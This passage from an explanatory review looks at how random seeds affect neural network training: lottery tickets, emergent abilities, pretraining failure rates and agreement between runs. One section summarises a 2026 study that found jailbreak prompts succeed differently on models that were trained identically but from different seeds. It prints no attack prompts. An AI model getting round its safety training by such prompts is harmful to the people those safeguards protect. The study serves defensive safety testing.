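- Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, reused a ticket's pattern of connections with new starting weights. It worked much better once they had reordered the pattern so that each unit's connections went to the unit with the most similar role in the new network. Even so, neither the reordered pattern nor the original ticket did well without some initial training of the full network.
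- Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, kept the pattern and the sign of each trained weight but drew the sizes at random. Networks that started this way came close to the accuracy of the full network.

A stronger version of the lottery ticket hypothesis needs no training of weights. According to the summary in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), a large enough random network provably contains a part that approximates whatever target network is chosen. This does not guarantee that gradient descent will find that part.

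The hypothesis holds up best in small networks. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) examines networks that learn logical formulas, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden units. The patterns that the trained networks relied on were often nearly present at the start. Training strengthened some patterns and discarded others, particularly in units where several competed. But in one representative run, removing 75% of the starting weights gave an accuracy of 85.6% before any retraining, so the choice of which weights to keep accounted for much of the accuracy by itself. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their explanation to small networks. The conjecture that large networks train more easily because they hold more tickets remains plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from toy tasks.

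### Networks that barely move

A rival account explains the benefit of width without any search. In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. Each weight then stays close to its starting value, and the output is almost a linear function of the changes:

f(x; w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Δ · ∇f(x; w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights, Δ is the change training makes to them, and ∇f(x; w₀) is the gradient of the output at the start. This gradient acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only changes how much each feature counts. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two inputs are according to these features. With a squared-error loss, a linear model has no bad local minima, so a wide enough network would fit its training data from practically any seed.

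This may describe some wide networks well, such as those of Jesus and colleagues that stayed close to their starting weights. But it can't explain success at sparse parity. The features are fixed before training begins, so they can't favour the right switches, and since parities don't correlate with one another, a short list of features can't serve them all. Barak and colleagues state this for any linear model with D features of length at most 1 and coefficients of total length at most R. If

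DR² < ε² × (n choose k)

then for some parity the loss stays above 1 − ε. With the hinge loss, one of the losses this covers, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, so such a model has learned almost nothing.

Even a wide network would need too much data to learn parities if its features stayed fixed. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that no model with fixed features can reach a low squared error on every parity unless the number of examples grows as nᵏ, which is 100 million for n = 100 and k = 4. In their experiments, networks of two widths had success rates of 96% and 98% with 2,000 examples. The comparison is rough because the proof gives only a growth rate, but a gap this large strongly suggests that these networks changed their features during training.

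### Starting in a good basin

Width can also improve the starting point. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2015) divides the weight space of a network with one hidden layer into regions called *basins*. Within a basin, each unit is active on a fixed set of training examples, and each output weight has a fixed sign. Any local minimum inside a basin is the lowest point of that basin, so a start is promising if its basin contains a point with low loss.

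Adding units never makes a basin worse, because setting their output weights to zero recovers the smaller network. For m training examples whose inputs are linearly independent, the chance that a random start with h hidden units lies in a basin containing the best possible loss for that width is at least

1 − m(3/4)ʰ

The 3/4 comes from a count similar to the one for lucky neurons. For each example, the network needs a unit that is active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random unit meets each condition half the time, so it meets both with probability 1/4 and fails with probability 3/4. All h units fail with probability (3/4)ʰ, and multiplying by the number of examples, m, bounds the probability that this happens on at least one of them. With 100 examples, the guaranteed chance of success is about 68% at 20 units and 99.9% at 40.

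Linear independence is a strong condition because each example must contain at least as many input numbers as there are training examples. A network trained on so little data may fit it perfectly and still fail on new examples. Safran and Shamir also prove a result for data that varies in only a few directions, but the width it requires grows exponentially with the number of directions. Their results concern only the shape of the loss, and they point out that gradient descent may leave a good basin before reaching its lowest point.

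### Large language models

These results don't show that large language models succeed because their width gives them lucky units. Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as language processing contain subtasks that resemble parity, where nothing works until several pieces are right at once. Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks usually did better on 16 real data sets, including credit and electricity data, especially with few training examples. They call these results preliminary, and the networks had at most three hidden layers.

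Language models also train on vast amounts of text, much of which they see only once or a few times. This is closer to the experiments with fresh examples, where extra width soon stopped helping, than to those with small data sets, where it helped most. Developers who build a larger model usually add layers and data along with width, so its better results can't be credited to width alone. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a search like the one in parity could contribute to how regularly language models improve as size and data increase, but they do not claim it is the only cause.

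Good subnetworks don't seem to be rare in models already pretrained on text. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when such models are trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check, updating a random subset of the weights is enough if the subset is large enough. This differs from the original picture of a single winning ticket, but because the models were already pretrained, we can't tell from this result how much their success depended on lucky starting weights.

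## Do abilities appear at a fixed size, or with a rising probability?

Some of language models' test scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion.

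Plots of ability against model size usually contain one run per size. Some runs of a training recipe can learn a skill that other runs of the same recipe never learn, so a jump between two neighbouring points might be luck. But the dispute over emergence was at first about whether the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the fact that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Suppose a model with N weights has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The probability it gives to the correct token is then

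q = exp(−(N/c)^α)

The probability q of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size N. Suppose a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right. If errors at different positions are independent, accuracy is about q^L. For a five-token answer, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − q), falls linearly with q, from 2.5 to 1 and then to 0.25.

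A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has about a 78% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, all four models they could query in the GPT-3 family did better than chance, and a measure that counts wrong tokens improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. They argue that some of the reported cases aren't real, but they don't deny that emergence can happen.

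Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He argued that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also pointed to a test of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the jump still appeared as a large kink in the loss. He had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores.

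Later work from the sceptical side supports him on prediction. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other listed answers, the correlation was that high for only 40% of the questions. Whether a model picks the right option depends on how much probability it gives to a few particular wrong ones, and that amount fluctuates as models grow. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, didn't restore the predictability.

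### Smooth odds and sudden runs

These arguments rest mostly on language models trained once at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained many copies at each size, and they propose that the probability of success changes smoothly with size. Results from single runs still jump, because each model either learns the skill or doesn't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as having two sides.

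The arithmetic is simple. If successful runs score s on average, failed runs score f, and a share p of runs succeed, then

mean score = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs score 5%, and a larger network raises the probability of success, p, from 0.3 to 0.6. The mean score rises from 27.5% to 50%, although hardly any single run scores near either figure. Someone who trains one network at each size has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of seeing the score jump from 5% to 80%. Both runs fail 28% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. In the remaining 12% of cases, the smaller network succeeds and the larger one fails, so the ability seems to disappear as size increases.

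The most common score also jumps from 5% to 80% when p passes one half. Repeating the runs would show the smoother trend, but an experimenter needs about 40 runs at each size for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in p from 0.3 to 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level.

### Adding longer numbers

In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with 200 seeds at each size. They varied depth and width separately, where width is the number of *attention heads* in a layer. Each head determines separately which earlier positions to take information from.

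The networks wrote the digits of each answer in reverse, so they had already worked out each carry when they needed it. Labels in the input paired digits with the same place value. For 34 + 28, the labels paired 3 with 2 and 4 with 8, and the answer started with the 2 of 62. Earlier work had found that with these two aids, transformers could add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any in training. Zhao and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, giving credit only for completely correct answers.

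At the smallest sizes, every run failed the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

A second task shows how much a single seed can mislead. Here the networks received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to count from one to the other. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 seeds at each size and drew a separate curve of score against size for each seed. To find the most abrupt curve, they used a measure from BIG-Bench:

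breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

Breakthroughness is positive for a rising curve and negative for a falling one. A curve that climbs from 5% to 81% in four equal steps has a breakthroughness of 4. With scores of 5, 6, 5, 80 and 81, the value is 76, because the one large step does not affect the median step size. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve, and seed 205 gave the straightest on a companion measure.

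These are extreme cases picked from 250. A seed number gives unrelated starting weights at each size, so each curve is in effect a series of separate random draws. So are the single curves in the older dispute, including those with a kink in the loss.

### Minimum capacity

The exception in the addition results was a real jump between two layers, where no run managed the longer sums, and three, where some runs did very well. When width varied instead, the same jump occurred between one head and two. Zhao and colleagues take these points to mark the *minimum capacity* for learning the task, though most seeds succeed only at larger sizes.

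To compare whole sets of scores, they used the Wasserstein distance. For two sizes with n runs each, it amounts to sorting both lists of scores, pairing them off in order, and computing

W = √( (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th scores in the two lists. The distance to the largest network's scores dropped sharply at the minimum capacity, when the first successful runs appeared. It shrank more gradually around the later size where successes began to outnumber failures. Someone with one run per size would probably notice only the later change, and would overestimate how large a network the task requires.

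Advocates of a threshold are right that there can be a fixed size below which an ability never appears, but above it there can be a range of sizes where the ability appears in only some runs. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that a task with many successive steps of reasoning may need at least a proportionate number of layers, which would explain such a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that transformers cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the idea that emergence is a mirage.

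Counts of failed runs are weaker evidence for such a limit. By the Wilson formula, 0 successes in 200 runs are compatible with a success probability as high as 1.9%. The smallest Game of Life network had enough capacity for its task, even though training rarely found a solution. A minimum capacity estimated from training runs therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the task, and a better recipe might lower it.

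The one-layer networks in the counting experiment are more convincing evidence of a fixed threshold. They were almost perfect on sequences up to 30 long, the longest in training, but every seed failed at length 60, at every width. If luck were the only obstacle, at least a few of the wider networks should have succeeded, as happens when adding units produces more lucky neurons. One layer is probably not enough to learn this skill with this training recipe.

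### When larger networks do worse

In counting networks with more layers, the average score fell and then rose again as width increased at a fixed depth. The share of successful runs (here those scoring above 50%) also fell and then recovered, but the average score among those runs kept improving.

The mixture formula explains how both can happen. Suppose failed runs stay at 5% accuracy while successful runs improve from 80% to 90%. If p, the share of runs that succeed, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the mean drops from 50% to 30.5%. Fewer of the larger networks learn to count, but those that do are better at it. A researcher who looked only at the mean would miss this and conclude that larger networks count worse.

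Wei had cited similar curves, in which larger language models get worse before suddenly improving, as a great example of emergence, and doubted that a different measure would make them smooth. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues kept the same measure but looked at many seeds, which separated the curve into two simpler trends. This doesn't prove that language models' curves have the same cause. It is also unclear why extra width hurts in the counting task when it helped in parity and the Game of Life. Zhao and colleagues suggest that different solutions compete during training.

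Competing solutions are easier to see in their grammar experiment. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that each fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule wrongly gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences like this, a network scores close to 100% if it has learned the correct rule and close to 0% if it has learned the other. It would have to mix the rules to score in between.

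### Two groups under a continuous score

An exact-match test can split networks into two groups even when they differ only slightly. If one network gives each correct token slightly more probability than any other token, and another gives it slightly less than the top alternative, the first may score 100% and the second zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a continuous score. For each test sequence, they took the lowest probability the network gave to any correct token, then averaged this over all sequences. They chose the lowest because errors are rare, and averaging over a long sequence would hide a single bad token.

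The scores still formed two groups at many sizes, most clearly for addition. In counting, the failed runs were more spread out. With two layers, about a quarter of the runs failed, and their losses formed a wide bump instead of a narrow peak.

This rules out the simplest version of the scoring objection. The lowest probability is still a demanding measure, because one weak token determines the result for a whole sequence. But it has no cut-off, so it can't turn small differences between networks into large ones in the way exact match does. The scoring and seed explanations are also compatible, since a plot with one run per size and all-or-nothing credit would exaggerate jumps for both reasons.

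### Language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two already trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

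The first version of the paper reports 20 random restarts for each mixture. The 2026 revision gives 80, although its appendix still gives 20 for the larger model. The results depended on both the mixture and the size:

| Model | Share of multiple-choice data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
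| 0.5 billion weights | over 20% | all runs above 25% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | all runs above 25% |

A score near zero is worse than guessing and means that the model failed to answer with one of the listed options, so the split at 10% is mainly between runs that learned the answer format and runs that didn't. The original 0.5-billion-parameter model had scored 39.5% before the restart, and the extra training did not fully restore that score. When they measured loss, Zhao and colleagues also saw low-scoring groups that accuracy had hidden, which is the opposite of what the scoring objection predicts.

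The larger model's consistency may be partly due to longer training, since it trained for five epochs and the smaller model for two, in each case to let the runs settle. If the larger model had 20 restarts, its 20 successes are compatible with a success probability as low as 84%.

Partial restarts are also weak evidence of how often full pretraining fails. All the copies of a model inherited the same lower layers from a single pretraining run, so the experiment can't show whether another seed would have produced different ones. It might also overstate the variation, because a trained network with random upper layers is an unusual starting point, and the model has only a short time to recover. Zhao and colleagues hoped that others would look for two groups in models pretrained from scratch.

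Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied fully pretrained models of 14 to 410 million weights in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Models trained from some random seeds never gained a given skill, and the share that did rose with model size. The researchers tracked the probability of the correct next token, a continuous measure. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model), usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

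To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied up to 16 attention patterns for each skill from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, without changing the weights. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In separate tests on artificial tasks, models with more attention heads reached a lower final loss. The researchers suspect that each head learns independently, so having more heads raises the chance that one learns the right pattern.

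Most of their tests used one prompt per skill, and the skills were simple, such as repeating a sequence or continuing a numbered list. Different prompts for the same skill began to work at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise less abruptly. Their evidence for sudden learning is therefore compatible with the smooth curves that the sceptics found in average scores.

Larger models also learned the skills earlier on average, which alone makes them more likely to succeed within a fixed training budget. Some of the small models counted as failures might therefore have learned the skill with more training, although a network below the minimum capacity would not have learned it however long it trained.

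## How often do language model pretraining runs fail, and do the successful ones agree?

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. A few groups have pretrained the same model from many random seeds, and they report failure rates from none in 20 to four in nine. Successful runs usually end with almost the same loss, but the resulting models can give different answers to many individual questions.

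### Counting failed runs

Van der Wal and colleagues analysed 50 PolyPythias runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on a collection of about 300 billion tokens. They counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. The only outliers were the two runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights.

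Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, where they made up one run in five. This is weak evidence that larger models are less stable, because two outliers placed at random among the 50 runs would share a size 18% of the time.

The rule can also miss failures, because it compares each run with the others. If k of ten runs fail equally badly and the rest all score the same, each failed run lies √((10 − k)/k) standard deviations below the mean. That distance is 3 standard deviations for one failure, 2 for two and about 1.5 for three, so a recipe that failed a third of the time might produce no outliers. The rule probably missed no failures here, because the same two runs stood out in both the loss curves and the statistics of the weights.

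In both of those runs, the weights began to develop differently long before the scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues wanted to use such signs to stop bad runs early, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably.

Oskin's recipe trained a 125-million-weight network of the same type as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 8.9 billion tokens of web text. Five of the nine seeds gave usable models. The gap between these and the four failures depends on the test. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the usable models scored about 25–27% and the failures between 0% and 21%. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical one of two sentences, the best failure scored 80%, the same as the weakest usable model.

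A month later, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reported five usable models out of eight. These are almost certainly eight of the nine runs in the earlier paper, because the architecture, data, number of steps, average perplexity of the usable models and range of perplexities in each group all match. The missing run is probably the failure that scored 0% on LAMBADA, since the lowest score in the later list is 15%. Adding the counts to get ten successes in 17 would count most of the runs twice.

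In a much larger sample, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024, *To FP8 and Back Again*) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from 188 seeds. They used BF16, a fast 16-bit number format that had become the standard for language models. Eighteen runs, about one in ten, diverged within the first 5% of training. None of 70 runs diverged in TF32, a slower format with three more binary digits of precision. If the format made no difference, all 18 failures would fall in the BF16 group only 0.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues stopped these runs at the 5% mark and suspect that the failure rate over a full run is higher.

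In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) saw no failures on clean text with 20 seeds at each of several sizes between about 480 million and 5.2 billion weights. By the Wilson formula, 20 runs without a failure at any one size are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16% at that size.

### Why the rates differ

| Model | Failed runs | What counted as a failure |
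|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 to 160 million weights | 0 of 40 | final accuracy far from that of other runs |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 2 of 10 | final accuracy far from that of other runs |
| GPT-2 type, 125 million weights | 4 of 9 | unusable model at the end of training |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, BF16 | 18 of 188 | divergence in the first 5% of training |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, TF32 | 0 of 70 | divergence in the first 5% of training |
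| Llama type, 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, clean text | 0 of 20 at each size | loss more than 0.5 above its lowest value for at least 600 steps in a row |

Different definitions of failure could alone account for much of the variation. A rise of 0.5 in the loss multiplies perplexity by e^0.5, or about 1.65. That would take a model from Oskin's usual perplexity of 19.2 to about 31.6. At least two of Oskin's four failures ended well below that, at 21.6 and 24.4. Zhang and colleagues would have counted these two runs as stable unless their loss had temporarily risen much further during training.

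Oskin's runs also used far fewer tokens per step than the PolyPythias runs, about 33,000 compared with about two million, so their gradients were much noisier. Oskin attributes the high failure rate to a lack of stabilising techniques, although the runs did use two common ones, raising the learning rate gradually at the start and capping the size of the gradient.

Noisy data can make an otherwise stable training setup diverge. Zhang and colleagues inserted random tokens, drawn from a set of only five, into clean text. Adding more noise made more runs diverge at every model size. Widening a ten-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion weights had little effect on the failure rate, but increasing the number of layers from 5 to 35 raised it steeply. The 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs even when only 5% of the tokens were noise.

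A larger model can be more likely to learn a given skill and also more likely to diverge. In the experiments with the Game of Life and parity, extra units gave a network more chances to find a solution. Zhang and colleagues counted runs that were already learning and then became unstable, and extra layers make that instability more likely.

None of these rates comes from the largest models, and even sets of medium-sized models are rare. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten models with 7 billion weights, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public.

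### Nine successes out of nine

Oskin also tested a recipe that had no failures in nine runs. It inserts one fixed rotation halfway through the network's 12 layers. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. The rotation splits this list into adjacent pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). It adds no trainable weights.

The successful runs also differed from the ordinary ones in that Oskin added a penalty to their loss. It pushed the outputs of the first six layers to be at right angles to the final prediction, and those of the last six to point towards it. Ordinary models show a similar but less sharp pattern without the penalty.

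| Recipe | Usable models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 of 9 |
| Penalty alone | 2 of 8 |
| Penalty and a rotation that mixes all 768 numbers | 7 of 8 |
| Penalty and the rotation in pairs | 9 of 9 |

The penalty alone made training worse. One of its two successes had a perplexity of 33.0, higher than that of two ordinary runs Oskin counted as failures, so one success in eight might be a fairer count. According to Oskin, a model can easily satisfy the penalty by using only a few of its 768 dimensions, which leaves it too few to compute with. With the rotation, the model no longer has to build the required arrangement from scratch. Training can also adapt easily to the version in pairs, because that version only reorders numbers and flips signs, which the neighbouring weights can largely undo.

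Fisher's exact test shows how strong the evidence is. There were four failures among the 18 runs with ordinary training or the rotation in pairs. If both recipes were equally reliable, the probability that all four would be ordinary runs is

(9 choose 4) / (18 choose 4) = 126 / 3,060 ≈ 0.04

Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to about 0.08. That is suggestive but not strong evidence, particularly as Oskin tried several variants and the best of several tends to look better than it is. There is much stronger evidence that the rotation repairs the damage done by the penalty, since the same test gives about 0.002 for two successes in eight against nine in nine.

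None of the recipes in this comparison used the rotation without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the rotation would help ordinary training. Oskin also advises caution in comparing runs that used the rotation with the ordinary runs. The rotation may make runs more reliable, but it didn't improve the usable models, whose average perplexity was nearly the same with it (19.18) as without it (19.17).

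### Similar loss, different answers

Two models can give the same answer by luck. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two runs agree no more often than chance and 1 when their answers are identical. On multiple-choice questions it settled at about 0.5. With four options chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Similar scores alone would produce less agreement. Two models that each answered a random half of the questions correctly, and picked a random wrong option on the rest, would give the same answer to only a third of the questions.

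Agreement between seeds was highest early in training, at about 0.7 near step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all giving the same wrong default answers at that point. Later, each run's answers moved steadily closer to its final answers, while its agreement with other seeds stayed at about 0.5.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models gave to every possible next token. For two models p and q, their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

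D(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) )

summed over all tokens s, then averaged over contexts and pairs of seeds. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

The models went through four phases. Until about step 16, they all gave every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then became much less alike until about step 2,000, as they started to use context. After that, they slowly became more alike again. This happened faster in the larger models, while the smallest ended about as different from each other as they had begun.

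The models kept getting better at predicting text even as their predictions grew less alike. This can happen because models can improve in different ways. Suppose the next word is truly A or B with equal probability, and two models start by giving 25% each to A, B, C and D. One then learns to give A 70% and B 20%, the other learns the reverse, and both give C and D 5% each. Each model's divergence from the truth falls from 0.69 to 0.29, but the divergence between the models rises from 0 to 0.63.

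Models trained from different seeds differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and much less on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues compared only five seeds, including seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million weights, so their figures for that size probably understate how similar ordinary successful runs are.

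Loss curves can be extremely regular across model sizes. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and on images turned into tokens. They subtracted their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach from each curve, divided the result by its final value, and rescaled training time to run from 0 to 1. The curves for different sizes then nearly coincided.

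A simple formula explains why. Suppose a model with N weights has the following loss after t tokens:

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + N^(−ν)

Here L₀ is the lowest reachable loss, and μ and ν are positive constants. If t is chosen to give the lowest loss for the available computing budget, the second term is always r = ν/μ times the third. After a fraction x of training, the rescaled loss is then

(r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

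The rescaled loss curve doesn't depend on the number of weights, so models of every size follow the same curve. When the learning rate fell to zero towards the end of training, rescaled curves for different model sizes differed less than unscaled curves for a single size trained with different seeds. This is because dividing by a run's own final loss removes much of the variation due to chance. The curves no longer matched when Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate or the amount of data badly.

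Models with regular loss curves can still give different answers to particular questions, because the loss is an average over a vast number of tokens. One model may correctly predict a rare name that another gets wrong, while the other does better on different tokens. Averages over groups of similar questions also often vary little between runs. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), scores for how well a model had learned each of 34 grammatical phenomena usually varied little across three seeds in each of 96 training conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, though in a tenth of cases it was at least 0.16.

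### Unfamiliar inputs and safety

Disagreement matters most on inputs that the usual tests don't cover. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from a single pretraining run. The copies scored alike on the usual test but very differently on sentence pairs with swapped nouns. In 2022, D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds could have nearly equal accuracy but differ in individual predictions and measured biases.

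Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether this also applies to safety training. They took models with 1 billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data sets, using three seeds per data set. They gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, which made 150 models. They then ran each model 20 times on each of 3,212 prompts designed to get round its safety training, and correlated the prompts' success rates between every pair of models.

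| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed therefore changed which prompts worked far more than a new safety-training seed did, and replacing the data as well made little further difference. Even 0.811 overstates the agreement in one respect, because some prompts are easy or hard for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues removed these shared effects for a subset of the prompts, which widened that subset's gap between the first two rows of the table from 0.210 to 0.525.

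The data set accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse overall, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The same attack worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A developer can therefore learn something about a recipe's general safety from one model, but not where the next model's weak points will be.

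Reusing the seed doesn't solve this. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, on different hardware and software. The two new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained from different seeds were. Tiny rounding differences were apparently enough to give each run its own weaknesses, so safety tests need to be repeated on every newly pretrained model. The models in this study are small, and larger ones may agree better, as they did in Fehlauer and colleagues' work.

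### Comparing methods with few seeds

Variation between seeds also makes it hard to tell whether a new method works. Suppose a method truly raises the score by g, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between one run with the method and one without it then has a standard deviation of σ√2. If scores follow a bell curve, the method will look harmful with probability

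Φ( −g / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When g equals σ, this is 24%. With three runs of each kind it falls to 11%.

Effects are often no larger than the variation between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores for its fine-tuned model of 35 billion weights varied more between seeds than between any of the data sets or recipes tested. The estimated standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 percentage points, but this came from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Scores vary less on some benchmarks. Among the pretrained models in *Physics of Language Models*, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, changed relatively little over eight seeds.

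Research on *pre-pretraining* shows how relying on a single run can mislead. The method trains a model briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before it sees any real text. A 2025 study reported that this let a model with 1 billion weights reach the same loss with 33% less text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) points out that this figure came from one run.

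They repeated the experiment in six natural languages, using three seeds for each setup. Their smallest models covered 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). The method helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt with all three in six, and helped with some seeds but hurt with others in the remaining 22.

If the method did nothing and each result were a coin toss, about six combinations would show three gains, six would show three losses, and 36 would be mixed. There were six consistent losses, as expected by chance, but 20 consistent gains, many more than expected. The method therefore probably helps on average, even though a single run can easily show a loss. In English, the language of the original study, seven of the eight combinations gave consistent gains. Riazhskykh and colleagues compared several artificial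 languages with the same ordinary runs, so many of the results are not independent. They also trained on only about 655 million tokens, very little for models of this size.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found a much steadier benefit in larger models. With 3 billion weights and 21 billion tokens of text, the average score on ten benchmarks rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds. They suggest that larger batches made the results steadier by reducing gradient noise. That is plausible, but the model and the amount of text were also much larger than in Riazhskykh and colleagues' experiments.

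Results from the same three seeds don't make clear why the method works. The usual explanation is that bracket strings teach a model something about grammar, which should raise its BLiMP score. That score changed by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. Someone who had trained only one seed might have taken the result as support for this explanation (with the third seed) or as evidence against it (with the first).

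For most of their other setups, Yamaguchi and colleagues were limited to one run each, so instead of running more seeds they averaged scores over several checkpoints from the second half of training. In six of 12 comparisons, the effect on grammar had opposite signs at the last checkpoint and in the average. The effect on the ten benchmarks never changed sign. Averaging over checkpoints removes short-lived fluctuations and takes little extra compute, but it can't show what results another seed would have given.

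## Why do some seeds fail in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. In *fine-tuning*, they train it on a smaller set of examples of a particular task, each with a correct answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers or actions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods start from weights that already work, but some fine-tuning runs never do better than guessing, and reinforcement learning results can vary even more.

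### Failed runs with BERT

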